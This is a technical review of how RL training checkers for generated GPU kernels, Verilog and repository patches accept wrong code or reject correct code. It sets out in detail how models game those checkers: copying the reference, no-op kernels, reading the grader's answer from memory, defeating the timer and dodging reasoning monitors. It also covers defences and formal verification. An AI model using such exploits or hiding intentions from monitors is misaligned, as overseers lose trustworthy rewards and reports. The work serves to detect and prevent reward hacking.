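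The evidence that the mistakes came before training is fairly strong, but selection can still do harm. In the group of eight, wrong programs make up three quarters of the accepted ones throughout, yet these accepted wrong programs grow from 37.5% to 75% of everything the policy writes. The policy can therefore write more and more wrong code that passes while the share of wrong programs among those rewarded stays constant. The held-out scores are better evidence that the damage was small.

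A model may need more than 400 steps to learn to exploit the tests, so Zhang also ran the two smaller models for 800 steps, three times with each reward, and again found no growth in the measures of exploitation. This is good evidence that exploitation did not increase in DeepSeek-Coder. The evidence is weaker for Llama, because a rise of about four points over the run would have gone undetected about 63% of the time.

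All of these models had between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the tasks were short. A stronger model might pass the tests in ways that an untrained one never does, and longer programs leave more room for bugs that tests miss. Wrong programs that passed the tests didn't do much damage in this experiment, but that doesn't establish that the same is true for a large model over a long training run.

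### When the checker rejects correct programs

A correct program that the checker rejects gets the same negative advantage as a wrong one. If the checker always rejects one kind of correct program but accepts others, the policy can learn to write the others. Training then takes longer and the policy's programs are less varied, but they can still become correct.

Egashira and colleagues tested an extreme case in which the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo3-7B kept using English but added repetitive words that interfered with the language detector. Accuracy eventually rose in both cases, so even this many false rejections only delayed learning.

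The policy can't adapt in this way when passing depends on information that isn't in the task. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that this was common in SWE-Gym, a collection of bug reports and tests from real software projects. Two language models looked for tests that might reject a correct fix, then wrote and ran alternative fixes to confirm the problem. They found such tests in 55% of the 2,001 tasks.

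A 9-billion-parameter model failed some of the original tasks in all eight attempts. In a sample, 74% of these tasks had faulty tests that the researchers couldn't repair by clarifying the task, compared with 20% of the tasks the model sometimes solved. Many tasks that look too hard are therefore impossible to pass except by luck.

The impossible tasks did little damage during training, because groups in which every rollout fails don't affect the update. The faulty tasks that the model sometimes solved were more harmful, since they supplied about a fifth of the groups that did affect it. One task was to add a warning that a feature was going away. The task description didn't specify the wording, but the test required the exact sentence from the original project. In one group, all eight rollouts added a warning, but only the two that reproduced the sentence passed. Four others failed only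 because they worded it differently, so the update rewarded guessing or remembering the sentence.

Zhang and colleagues then trained the model on either 512 original tasks or 512 audited tasks of similar difficulty, with three runs for each set. The model scored 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on two held-out benchmarks after training on the audited tasks than after training on the original ones. Its average gain over its untrained score was 3.9 points with the audited tasks and 1.4 points with the original ones. Replacing only the tasks that the model never solved gave a gain of 0.9 points, so it was less effective than checking the tests. Part of the audited set's advantage may have come from its hard tasks, which were possible to solve.

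In the same study, Zhang and colleagues also tried to reduce false acceptances. About 26% of the distinct patches that passed the audited tasks' tests were wrong, and the researchers added tests that caught a quarter of such patches. Held-out scores didn't change detectably. But the benchmarks' own tests also accept some wrong patches, so the scores might not reflect an improvement.

A checker that uses a reference implementation can cause similar problems. If the tolerance for GPU kernels is too tight, training would push the policy to add numbers in the same order as the reference, which may be slower. If a Verilog task has a timing requirement that the prompt doesn't state, training would reward the policy for guessing the delay.

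### How good the checker has to be

Training on weak tests can work despite the checker's errors because most verdicts are still right, and a J well above zero is usually enough for a policy to improve. This is consistent with the small held-out difference in Zhang's experiment, where most tasks had few false acceptances.

The argument that average error rates hide the damage explains why checkers with similar rates can have such different effects. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer produced fewer errors at the start but a worse model. In Zhang's experiment, the average hid the 77 tasks on which nearly half of the reward went to programs that failed the extra tests. Gupta and Joshi reconcile the two positions by arguing that whether the policy can learn to trigger an error matters more than the error rate. This explains most of the results, but not why Llama-3.1-8B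 collapsed under random errors.

The second position seems safer for a checker that compares programs with a reference, because such a checker repeats its errors. A high average J is a good reason to expect some improvement, but it is weak evidence that the trained policy's programs are correct. A trainer would learn more by regularly running a sample of accepted rollouts through much stronger tests and recording the results for each task. In the group of eight, this could reveal at the first step that three out of four accepted programs were wrong, while the average reward would only keep rising.

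## How models exploit the checker, and what stops them

Most of the false acceptances described so far were ordinary mistakes that the tests missed. A policy can also earn the reward with a program that exploits the checker. *KernelBench-Verified* describes an example of each kind, both written by GPT-5.5.

One kernel normalises groups of numbers using their variance, which it computes as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. This saves a pass over the data but magnifies rounding error when the two quantities are close. The kernel's error was below 0.0001 on the standard inputs but reached 0.236 when the inputs were three times as large. The kernel would contain this bug whatever the checker did.

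The other kernel had to compute ReLU. It checks whether the input has the dimensions that KernelBench uses for this task. If so, it returns the input unchanged, which is correct because all the test values lie between 0 and 1. For any other dimensions, it runs a real ReLU kernel. The standard check accepted the program and measured a 374x speedup.

The dimension check does nothing useful for ReLU and makes sense only as a way to recognise the test. That gives a workable definition of an exploit, because it depends on what the code does and not on what the model intended. Better test inputs will usually expose a bug, but an exploit can be harder to find because some exploits give the right output on every possible input.

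### Calling or copying the reference

Comparing outputs doesn't show whether a program did the work itself. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained models to write kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's language for programming GPUs. The reward for a correct kernel was 0.3 plus its speedup over PyTorch, so a program that just called PyTorch had a speedup of 1 and received 1.3.

In early experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model often exploited the checker. Some of its programs copied the PyTorch code. Others contained a broken kernel and fell back on PyTorch when the kernel failed, or inherited the reference's method and added nothing.

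GRPO makes the problem worse on hard tasks. If one of 16 rollouts copies the reference and the other 15 fail, the copy gets an advantage of about +3.87, the same as a real solution would get. Baronio and colleagues therefore switched to a stronger 32-billion-parameter model, which could earn rewards without cheating. It still took shortcuts on tasks with several operations, writing kernels for the simple ones and leaving the compute-heavy convolution to PyTorch.

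Tehrani and colleagues found six types of exploit while training GPT-5, all of which avoid the real work. They used two defences. A program first traces which functions the submitted code refers to and gives zero reward if none of them is a kernel. GPT-5 then reads the code to look for known types of exploit, and can also report new ones.

*Dr. Kernel* uses a record of which kernels actually run. The table shows which exploits each automatic check should catch, judging by how the checks work.

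| Type | What the program does | Tracing the code | Recording what runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline kernel | Calls PyTorch and has no kernel of its own | Yes | Yes |
| Forgotten kernel | Defines a kernel but never calls it | Yes | Yes |
| Ghost optimisation | Puts the kernel in a branch that never runs | No | Yes |
| Identity kernel | Uses PyTorch, then runs a kernel that copies the result | No | No |
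| No-op kernel | Runs kernels that add 0 or multiply by 1 | No | No |
| Unused output | Runs a kernel and ignores its result | No | No |

In *Dr. Kernel*, progress stopped after about 50 training steps without a check that recorded what ran. With the check, the share of programs that cheated on KernelBench's multi-operation tasks fell from about 20% to 3% during training. The same check produced those percentages, so they leave out programs that run a useless kernel.

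A more direct remedy is to measure the share of GPU time spent in the model's own kernels. In one program from *Dr. Kernel*, that share was only 0.014%, and PyTorch accounted for the rest. *Dr. Kernel* added this share to the reward for correct programs, and more of the trained model's programs then beat PyTorch by at least 20%.

Trainers could also give a smaller reward for matching PyTorch's speed. Tehrani and colleagues gave a correct kernel that was no faster than the baseline about half the maximum reward. Such a reward helps a policy that is still learning to write working kernels, but it also encourages copying.

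### Obtaining the checker's answer

The checker has to compute the right answer, and a program running alongside it may access it. Baronio and colleagues found such a flaw in KernelBench. The reference ran just before the candidate, and the candidate could receive the same memory for its output. A kernel that filled in only part of that memory still passed, because the rest already held the reference's answer. They fixed this by running the candidate first.

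A kernel that accidentally leaves some of its output unwritten would also pass because of this flaw. Once the reward favours such kernels, the policy can learn to write less and less of the output.

In 2025, Sakana AI had to correct its results for a similar reason. It had announced very large speedups from its AI CUDA Engineer, a system that searches for faster kernels. After outside users questioned the speedups, the company acknowledged that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

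The evaluation group METR described a more targeted case in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). OpenAI's o3 had to make a program faster, and it wrote code that searched the running process for the answer the grader had already computed and returned that answer. Running the candidate first would block this too, as long as the candidate can't access a copy of the answer before it finishes.

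### Defeating the timer

Rewarding speed also relies on the assumption that the checker's timer covers all the work. *CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways its policy's programs broke this assumption.

**Some programs moved work outside the timed queue.** A GPU can process several queues of work at once, but KernelBench timed only the main one, so the timer stopped before these programs had finished. In the initial version of the training system, 82 of 250 programs (32.8%) did this, which produced an apparent 18-fold overall speedup. Changing the prompt wasn't enough to stop it, so the researchers made the timer wait for every queue.

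**Deferred work.** A program can return an object that looks like a result but computes nothing until the checker reads it, after the timer has stopped. GitHub users discovered this exploit. The checker now confirms that the output is an ordinary tensor with its own memory before stopping the timer.

**Stored results.** Some programs saved an output and returned it again when a later input occupied the same place in memory. The new input held different numbers, so the old output should have failed, but it was occasionally within the checker's tolerance. Placing each input at a new address would prevent this version of the exploit. Testing more inputs also helps, and Li and colleagues use 1,000 instead of KernelBench's five.

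The policy also learned to reduce settings such as the batch size so that its programs had less to compute. A checker can prevent this by setting the sizes itself and checking the dimensions of the output.

Li and colleagues added some general precautions. When a reward jumps sharply, another model reviews the code alongside the three most similar exploits from a growing collection. They also cap rewards at 1.5 standard deviations above the average, which limits how much the policy learns from any one program, even if it is a real breakthrough.

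Any speedup above 3x must be reproduced on another GPU. This detects random timing errors well but exploits poorly, since an exploit would work just as well on the second machine. After these changes, the final model had an average speedup of 3.12x on KernelBench and a median of 1.42x.

### How much exploits inflated a benchmark

*KernelBench-Verified* (July 2026) tested seven models on KernelBench, leaving out the three tasks whose answer is always zero. Each model made five attempts per task, and the fastest correct one counted. The researchers changed the timing comparison and the correctness tests.

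They let PyTorch use TF32 for timing, a mode in which recent Nvidia GPUs multiply 32-bit matrices on faster circuits with slightly less precision. Turning it on takes one line of code. KernelBench had left TF32 off, so a kernel that used these circuits looked much faster than PyTorch without containing any new idea.

For correctness, a kernel had to pass on four versions of each input:

- **The original values**, which repeat the standard test.
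- **Values three times as large**, which can cause overflow and larger rounding errors.
- **Values a hundredth of the size**, which can cause trouble in logarithms and in divisions by small numbers.
- **Values with the opposite sign**, which expose any program that relies on positive inputs.

The negative values caught the most failures, including the ReLU shortcut. The dimensions stayed the same, partly because designing a kernel for one size is a legitimate way to make it fast. Varying them would not have exposed the ReLU shortcut, which runs a real kernel at every size except the one tested, so Sarkar's shape fuzzing would have missed it despite catching many planted bugs.

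The table shows the results with both changes. A speedup below 1 means that a model's correct kernels were slower than PyTorch on average.

| Model | Average speedup | Tasks solved | Tasks faster than PyTorch |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 98.4% | 53.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.80 | 90.7% | 51.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.61 | 89.9% | 39.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.60 | 87.9% | 42.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.57 | 94.3% | 40.5% |
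| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.48 | 96.8% | 42.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.47 | 93.5% | 40.9% |

GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 under the original protocol to 0.88. Most of that drop came from the timing comparison, which is unrelated to exploits. On tasks that chain several operations, the new baseline alone lowered its speedup from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests then lowered it only to 0.85.

The hidden tests had a larger effect on single operations, where they reduced the speedup from 1.37 to 1.17. The new baseline then lowered it further to 0.90. On a logarithmic scale, which suits ratios, the baseline accounts for roughly four fifths of the combined fall in these two groups.

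A test with 16-bit numbers supports this reading. PyTorch uses the faster circuits for these numbers by default, so the baseline needed no correction. GPT-5.5 averaged 1.63 times PyTorch's speed on the multi-operation tasks. The models could write useful kernels, but the original comparison exaggerated how useful the kernels were.

The results are similar when counted by task. On 53 of the 250 tasks, the new baseline at least halved some model's speedup, but the hidden tests changed no verdicts. On another 29, the hidden tests rejected a kernel that had passed before, but the baseline didn't halve any model's speedup. Both happened on six more. The hidden tests therefore changed a verdict on 35 tasks, though some of the kernels they rejected had bugs like the one in the normalisation kernel rather than exploits.

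#### What survived the hidden tests

After both changes, 453 kernels were still faster than PyTorch. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each read all of them and flagged the same six. The researchers decided that two of the six were legitimate because they only fixed the length of a loop to match the task, and that the other four were hacks.

That label is debatable for at least two of them. One kernel calculates running products and stops as soon as a product reaches zero, leaving zeros in the remaining places. This shortcut is valid unless an infinity or invalid number comes later, because the product otherwise stays at zero. Another kernel looks more like a bug than an attempt to fool anyone. It reads a list of targets along the wrong axis, but it passes because the final answer is an average over a billion random elements and barely changes.

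In a clearer case, a kernel replaces the last normalisation step with a constant. The constant is correct whenever every cluster in the data receives some weight, as it did in every test input.

KernelBench's prompt includes the code that generates the test inputs, so the models had seen it. For these four tasks, the researchers removed this code and the exact sizes, then asked for new kernels. None of the new kernels had the earlier problem. This is encouraging, but four tasks is a small sample, and hiding the sizes also withholds information that legitimate kernels need. One legitimate kernel ran 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch partly because it was written for exactly 64 channels.

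### Defences

#### Isolating the reference

The strongest defence is to put the reference, its outputs and the timer where the candidate can't reach them. The checker sends inputs to a separate process, which runs the candidate and returns its outputs, and the comparison happens outside that process. This should stop a program from obtaining the checker's answer however capable the policy is, even if the trainer didn't foresee the method.

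Contest programs are easy to isolate because they only read and print text. Kernels are harder to isolate because their inputs can be very large. The input to the ReLU task is about 6.4 gigabytes, and copying that much data between processes for every test is slow, which is a good reason to run the kernel and the reference in the same process. *Dr. Kernel* starts a new process for each evaluation to contain crashes, but this protects the answer only if the reference runs outside that process.

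Verilog modules run inside a simulator and have fewer opportunities to interfere with the checker. But they can still use commands that write files or end the simulation, so the checker should accept a module only after confirming that every planned comparison took place.

Isolation can't stop a program from calling PyTorch, because the program needs PyTorch to run. It also can't stop a program from recognising its inputs.

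#### Fresh and secret inputs

Drawing new inputs after the policy has submitted its program prevents the policy from storing the answers in it, but doesn't stop every exploit. The ReLU shortcut relied only on the test values never being negative, so it would have passed any number of fresh draws from the same range.

The range of inputs therefore has to be secret too, or cover everything the task permits. Secrecy is likely to become less effective during training, because a policy that never sees the inputs still receives rewards that depend on them, and can learn from those rewards which shortcuts work. *KernelBench-Verified* acknowledges that models could anticipate its four fixed transformations. Covering the whole permitted range is safer, because a program that handles all of it has done the task.

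#### Banning certain code

Baronio and colleagues gave zero reward to programs that used PyTorch's operators, contained error handling that could hide a fallback, or included the Python keyword `pass`. The programs that inherited from the reference implementation had contained `pass`. These rules take almost no time to apply and probably helped. With 16 attempts per task and eight rounds of revision per attempt, the 32-billion-parameter model solved 82% of 100 test tasks after training, up from 56% before.

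Bans also reject good programs. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel for *KernelBench-Verified* that used Nvidia's library for a matrix multiplication and merged the four operations after it. With 16-bit numbers, the kernel ran 1.7 times as fast as PyTorch. A rule against library operators would probably have denied it any reward, although few programmers could improve on that library. If the rule about `pass` is a plain text search, a program could also lose its reward because a comment mentions a "second pass" over the data.

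Models can also satisfy a ban without doing the intended work. AutoTriton, an earlier system, gave zero reward to any program without the marker that declares a kernel in Triton, a Python-like language for GPUs. According to *Dr. Kernel*, its released model still cheated on about 10% of single-operation tasks, for example by declaring kernels and never calling them. A check that records which kernels run is harder to fool this way, and it rejects fewer legitimate programs because it doesn't depend on how they are written. Catching kernels that run but do nothing useful still requires measuring their share of GPU time.

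#### Attacking the checker before training

Trainers can look for these weaknesses themselves. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, generated wrong answers designed to fool a checker and ran each one through a faulty checker and a stricter one. Any answer that only the faulty checker accepted pointed to a flaw that needed fixing.

One checker for short Python programs initially accepted 55 of 100 wrong programs, partly because it gave credit for printing the expected text. Requiring the function to return the right value reduced this to 26, and adding hidden tests reduced it to zero. Ray planted the faults and designed the attacks, so the last result shows only that the final checker withstood those attacks.

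Ray also tested existing checkers for maths answers. A widely used one accepted 10 of 60 wrong responses, all of which mentioned the right number without giving it as the final answer. A stricter one accepted none of the 60. The stricter checker could interpret only 76 of the 100 responses, compared with 90 for the other, but both accepted all 40 correct ones.

A third program, which checks structured data, rejected all 80 wrong responses, but only because it couldn't read any of them. Such a test therefore needs correct responses too.

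These experiments used a simple search over a fixed set of maths answers, not a language model. Guided only by the faulty checker's rewards, the search reached an average reward of 0.967, but the stricter checker accepted only 15.4% of its answers.

A trainer could use the exploits above to test a checker before training, by submitting programs that return zeros, return their input, leave their output unwritten, call the reference or postpone the work, and confirming that each one earns no reward. The trainer should also submit several correct programs with different designs to see whether the checker wrongly rejects any. These tests would take very little time compared with a training run, and they would have caught many of the problems that researchers discovered only after training had started.

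### Watching how the program was written

In repository tasks, the policy is an agent that can run commands, read files and sometimes use the internet, so it can find the answer before writing any code. *The Verification Horizon* describes agents that looked up the original fix online, searched the project's history or altered the tests. The final patch may still be correct, so the checker has to examine how the agent produced it.

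The Qwen Team had already removed later changes from the project histories and cut off internet access where a task didn't need it. This seems to have eliminated much of the benefit of searching locally. Rollouts that searched the history passed 56.6% of the time, slightly below the average of 60.0%. But the 4.3% of rollouts that retrieved a solution passed 72.3% of the time. These are correlations, and task difficulty may explain part of them.

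The researchers then added a monitor that examines each rollout's commands, network access and edits, and penalises suspicious patterns. At regular intervals, a reviewing model reads recent rollouts and adds any new tricks to the list of suspicious patterns. The table compares results from training with and without the monitor, averaged over three benchmarks of repository tasks.

| Share of attempts | Without monitor | With monitor |
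|---|---:|---:|
| Passed the tests, not flagged | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed the tests, flagged as a hack | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All that passed | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The monitor alone caused the fall from 28.57% to 0.56%, since both runs used tasks from the same kind of hardened environment. The rise in unflagged solutions suggests that the policy shifted toward solving the tasks. The total pass rate still fell by 7.7 points, so someone watching only the test results would have concluded that the monitor made the model worse.

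The weakness of this comparison is that the monitor also defines what counts as a hack. Training penalised whatever the monitor detected, so the policy could have lowered the figure either by cheating less or by cheating in ways the monitor doesn't recognise. The regular reviews reduce this risk, but they depend on another model detecting the new hacks.

### Whether a fixed reward can last

*The Verification Horizon* concludes from such results that no fixed reward function stays effective as the policy becomes more capable. Work on GPU kernels partly supports this. AutoTriton's rule led to kernels that never ran, and a model can satisfy a rule that some kernel must run by writing a kernel that adds zero. Each rule targeted a known trick, and the policy could switch to another.

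Other repairs keep working as the policy gets stronger. Once the timer waits for every queue, the policy gains nothing by moving work to another queue. Keeping the reference's answer out of reach also keeps working. For the 8-bit adder, the checker could test every possible input in an isolated process. That reward wouldn't need to change for a stronger policy, because no wrong adder would pass.

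The claim seems too strong in general, but about right for repository tasks, where tests capture only part of what the user wanted. GPU kernels fall in between. Many flaws in their checkers can be fixed permanently, but researchers usually found them because a policy had exploited them, and more capable policies will probably find others. Trainers should therefore expect to keep revising the checker, and should prefer fixes that make exploits impossible over rules against specific exploits.

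### Effects beyond wrong code

Discarding bad kernels and fixing the checker may not be enough after a model learns to exploit it, because the model's behavior may also have changed. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about exploits, then trained it on coding tasks they knew were vulnerable to them. When the model learned to cheat on these tasks, it also began to behave worse in other situations, including by deceiving people and sabotaging safety research.

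The researchers had made cheating unusually easy to learn, so the result shows that the effect can happen but not how common it is. The wording of the training prompt also made a large difference. When the researchers wrote in the prompt that exploiting the tests was acceptable in this setting, the model still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour mostly didn't appear. One plausible explanation is that the model no longer learned to associate cheating with being the kind of system that breaks rules.

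It is important to detect exploits early. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning often reveals a planned shortcut. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on coding tasks and penalised it when a monitor found signs of cheating in its written reasoning. The model learned to leave its intentions out of the reasoning and kept cheating.

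The Qwen Team's monitor penalises actions instead of written reasoning, and actions are harder to hide. But any detector that affects the reward also rewards the policy for avoiding detection, so the detector will report less cheating whether or not the cheating has stopped. Trainers who penalise what a monitor finds also need to look for exploits in at least one other way, and to keep those results out of the reward.

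## Replacing samples with proof

If a checker covers every permitted input, a program can't pass just by recognising the test inputs. Trying the inputs one by one is practical for an 8-bit adder but not for much larger designs. A solver can often give the same guarantee by reasoning about many inputs at once, and if the program doesn't match the reference, the solver returns an input on which their outputs differ.

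### Circuits without memory

To compare two combinational modules, a tool builds a circuit called a miter, which sends the same inputs to both modules and connects each pair of matching outputs to an XOR gate. The gate outputs 1 when its two inputs differ. The tool then uses a SAT solver, a program that looks for true/false values that satisfy a logical formula. *NotSoTiny* (2025), a benchmark for Verilog generation, describes the solver's task as determining whether any input assignment can produce different outputs.

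A multiplexer, for example, should output *a* when *s* is 1 and *b* when *s* is 0. The symbols `&`, `|`, `~` and `^` mean "and", "or", "not" and "exclusive or".

```
reference:        (s & a) | (~s & b)
wrong rollout:    (s & a) | b
correct rollout:  b ^ (s & (a ^ b))
```

The wrong rollout still uses *b* when *s* is 1. If *b* is 0, it matches the reference, since both reduce to `s & a`. If *b* is 1, it always outputs 1, while the reference outputs 0 when *s* is 1 and *a* is 0. The solver therefore returns *s* = 1, *a* = 0, *b* = 1, the only one of the eight inputs that exposes the bug.

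For the correct rollout, the solver can consider the two values of *s*. If *s* is 0, both programs output *b*. If *s* is 1, the reference outputs *a*, and so does the rollout, because the two copies of *b* cancel. The outputs therefore match for every input, which proves the programs equivalent. If *a* and *b* were 32-bit numbers, the same two cases would cover all 2⁶⁵ inputs.

A solver can also find the earlier bug that only one 32-bit code triggers. The program's condition fixes every bit of the code, so the solver can work out the value, whereas 100,000 random tests would almost certainly miss it.

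Other circuits are much harder. Large multipliers are a well-known example, because the solver has few shortcuts. A checker needs a time limit and a third verdict for when the solver runs out of time. *RTLREX* (2026), a system that recovers readable Verilog from networks of gates, returns "equivalent", "not equivalent" or "unknown".

### Circuits with memory

For a sequential module, the tool can use bounded model checking, which makes one copy of the combined circuit for each clock tick and passes the memory from each copy to the next. The solver then looks for any sequence of inputs, starting from reset, that makes the outputs differ.

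A pass covers every input sequence up to the chosen length. The earlier module had to recognise four particular bytes in a row, and a solver that covers a few more than four ticks can construct those bytes directly.

However, the result doesn't extend beyond the last tick checked. A 20-tick check would accept a counter that first goes wrong at tick 1,024. A longer check needs more copies of the circuit, which soon makes the problem too large to solve.

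Induction can remove the limit. The solver searches for a pair of states from which the two circuits can agree for *k* ticks and then disagree on the next. If no such pair exists, and a bounded check finds no disagreement in the first *k* ticks, the circuits agree forever. *Open-Source LLM-Driven Formal Verification* (2026) does both kinds of check with free tools, the front end SymbiYosys and the solver Z3.

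Induction is easy if two 32-bit counters output their counts. Equal counts stay equal after one tick, so a single step covers all 4.3 billion ticks. But if the counters output only an alarm, the solver may start them with different counts that have both kept the alarm off so far. It may then find a disagreement that could never happen after a real reset, which leaves the result inconclusive. An engineer would add the fact that the counts always match, but this is hard to automate when the rollout stores its count in another form.

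A compromise between sampling and proof is also possible. *Forbench* (Yang, Che and colleagues, 2026) lets the tester set each input value to either an ordinary number or a symbol that represents every possible number. A trainer could fix the timing of the resets and leave the data symbolic, which would cover less than a full proof but take less time.

### Proof as a filter and as a reward

*VeriThoughts* (Yubeaton, Nakkab and colleagues, 2025) used a solver to label training data. Its method is a round trip like the one Zhu and colleagues used. A Gemini model wrote a question for each existing Verilog module, DeepSeek-R1 answered it, and Yosys checked whether the new module was equivalent to the original. This produced over 20,000 labelled examples.

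An expert then examined 50 examples that had passed and 50 that had failed. All 50 passing examples had an accurate question and a correct answer. Among the failures, only the question was wrong in 33 cases, only the code in 8, and both in 9. The labels look reliable, although by the 3/N rule, 50 examples without an error still allow an error rate of up to 6%. The passing modules were also shorter, typically about 24 lines against 50, and less often sequential, so keeping only those for training would select easier tasks.

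Yubeaton and colleagues used the data for supervised training. Reinforcement learning for Verilog has mostly relied on simulation. Collini and colleagues contrast VeriThoughts with VeriReason on this point, since VeriReason's reward comes from testbenches. A reward based on formal verification could also give partial credit, because Yosys divides a design into small pieces of logic and *NotSoTiny* measures how many of them the generated module reproduces.

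*Reward-Weighted On-Policy Distillation* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026) used formal verdicts as a reward for a related task. Its model turns English descriptions into hardware assertions, which are rules that a circuit must obey, such as "an acknowledgement follows every request within three ticks".

The checker first assumes that the reference assertion holds and looks for behavior that breaks the model's assertion. It then swaps their roles. If it finds no violation either way, the assertions are equivalent, at least up to the number of ticks checked. If the model wrote "within five ticks", the reference implies the model's assertion but not the other way round, so the model's assertion is too weak. An assertion of "within two ticks" would be too strong. The rewards are 1 for an equivalent assertion, 0.6 for one that is too weak, 0.4 for one that is too strong, and 0 if neither implies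 the other.

The checker was accurate when it accepted an assertion. Zou and colleagues compared it with JasperGold, a commercial tool, on 379 assertions. The checker classed 144 of them as equivalent, and JasperGold gave the same result for all 144. JasperGold also accepted some assertions that the checker had rejected or couldn't decide.

Accurate acceptances weren't enough to make the training work well. GRPO raised the success rate measured by JasperGold on 79 human-written tasks from 70.9% to 74.7%, or about three tasks, but none of the eight GRPO configurations beat the starting model on the checker's own strict score. A better method trained the model to imitate a larger one on its own rollouts, using the verdicts to select and weight them. It reached 78.8%, compared with 77.2% for imitation without the verdicts, though the confidence intervals overlap. The verdicts may have been more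 useful for choosing what to imitate than as the only source of feedback.

### GPU kernels over the real numbers

*Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) presents Volta, a tool that compares two kernels written in PTX, Nvidia's low-level GPU language. Volta runs each kernel with symbols instead of numbers to get a formula for every output. For a softmax over two values, a simple kernel gives the first formula below. A fast one, which subtracts the larger value *M* to avoid overflow, gives the second.

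e^x₀ / (e^x₀ + e^x₁)

e^(x₀−M) / (e^(x₀−M) + e^(x₁−M))

Multiplying the top and bottom of the second formula by e^M gives the first. Volta proves such equalities by algebra, unlike Mirage, which checks them with random tests in finite fields.

Volta also has to handle threads that can run in any order. It runs them in one order and records which locations each thread reads and writes between barriers, the points where threads wait for each other. If two threads use the same location without a barrier between them, and at least one writes to it, the kernel has a data race. Driscoll and colleagues prove that if a kernel has no race or deadlock, every order gives the same result, so checking one is enough.

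The method is sound, meaning it never proves two kernels equivalent if they differ as calculations on real numbers. For a defined class of kernels, it is also complete, meaning it never rejects an equivalent pair. In this class, the number of threads, the tensor sizes, the memory addresses and the branches can't depend on the data. Matrix multiplication, convolution and attention usually qualify, but sorting doesn't. The completeness proof covers addition, multiplication and exponentials of polynomials, and Volta doesn't support square roots.

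Volta proved 26 pairs of kernels equivalent, each in under three minutes. A few pairs compared a kernel with itself, but the others included a convolution written by a language model and three matrix multiplications written by Claude Code.

Volta also found defects that are hard to detect by testing. Three of the seven kernels in a well-known Nvidia tutorial had data races because they relied on automatic synchronisation that Nvidia later stopped guaranteeing. While verifying the convolution, the researchers found that code could make 64 threads read an array of 48 elements without raising an error on three generations of GPU. Nvidia's memory checker also missed this, but Volta detected it.

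Volta's evaluation checked only the first block of threads in each kernel, which would be a serious gap in training. In one matrix multiplication, that block computes 1/4,096 of the output. Checking one block is reasonable if every block behaves alike, but a policy could learn to do the work properly only in the first block. Checking a few random blocks would make this more likely to be caught, but it would bring back sampling.

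*LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) covers the whole kernel and compares it directly with the PyTorch task. It uses Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A fixed program translates the kernel into Lean, and the system then proves that the kernel has no data races. Language-model agents divide the kernel into segments and prove that these match the PyTorch calculation, and the proof fails if an agent makes a mistake.

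The theorem comes from the task, not from the agents. Any training reward would need the same rule, since a policy that could choose what to prove would learn to choose something easy.

With GLM 5.3, LARK proved 10 of 12 single-operation kernels in PTX. Claude Opus 5.5 proved all five kernels that combine several operations. In another test, LARK rejected all 42 kernels that the researchers had deliberately broken.

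LARK also proved nine of ten kernels from public libraries, after small adaptations such as treating a 64-bit index as a 32-bit one. In the tenth, a softmax kernel from the llm.c project, one thread reads a value while another may be writing it. The kernel then discards the value, so its output is still right and comparing outputs could not reveal the race. Rejecting the kernel is strict, but a race that is harmless now could cause errors if someone later changes the code.

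### Adding floating point

Volta and LARK treat the numbers as exact real numbers, which avoids having to choose a tolerance. The order of additions doesn't change the sum of real numbers. In the earlier example of adding five numbers, the correct kernel would therefore pass, while the one that always returned 0 would fail.

But exact arithmetic also hides rounding errors. The variance formula in GPT-5.5's normalisation kernel is algebraically correct, so the kernel could be proved correct over the real numbers despite its rounding errors. Zhang and colleagues therefore still test each kernel numerically.

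In *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026) translate both the PyTorch task and the kernel into Lean, then prove that the two calculations give identical results in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. They leave functions such as the exponential undefined and assume only that both calculations use the same function. VerCors, a separate tool for parallel programs, checks that the kernel's threads access memory safely.

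They tried 30 KernelBench tasks, with up to five valid attempts each.

| Model | Proved equivalent in Lean | Proved safe in VerCors | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5 | 30 | 23 | 22 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18 | 23 | 11 |

The proofs revealed differences that ordinary tests would probably miss. GPT-5.6 Terra's softmax used a maximum function that ignores NaNs, whereas the reference propagates them. One of Claude's kernels returned −0 where the reference returned +0. Whether the NaN difference matters depends on the task, while the difference in the sign of zero is harmless in most uses.

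Requiring identical results is very restrictive, because the order of the additions becomes part of the specification. A kernel that splits a sum among many threads, which is how GPUs add quickly, would usually fail. Browne and colleagues weren't trying to produce fast kernels. For a reward that includes speed, a proof over the real numbers combined with a numerical test seems more practical.

### What a verdict costs

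The table compares several checks with the simulator that Zhu and colleagues used. Total times are calculated for 614,000 rollouts, the earlier estimate for their training run. The simulator runs 32 checks in parallel, and the total times for the other checks assume the same.

| Check | One verdict | 614,000 rollouts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Simulation of Verilog modules | 15 per second in parallel | 11 hours |
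| Zou and colleagues' solver, simple assertions | 0.4 seconds | 2 hours |
| The same solver at its time limit | 60 seconds | 13 days |
| Volta on a fast attention kernel | about 160 seconds | 5 weeks |

The tasks differ, so the table gives only a rough idea. Solvers are already fast enough for small, easy problems, but a modest number of hard ones could take up most of the running time.

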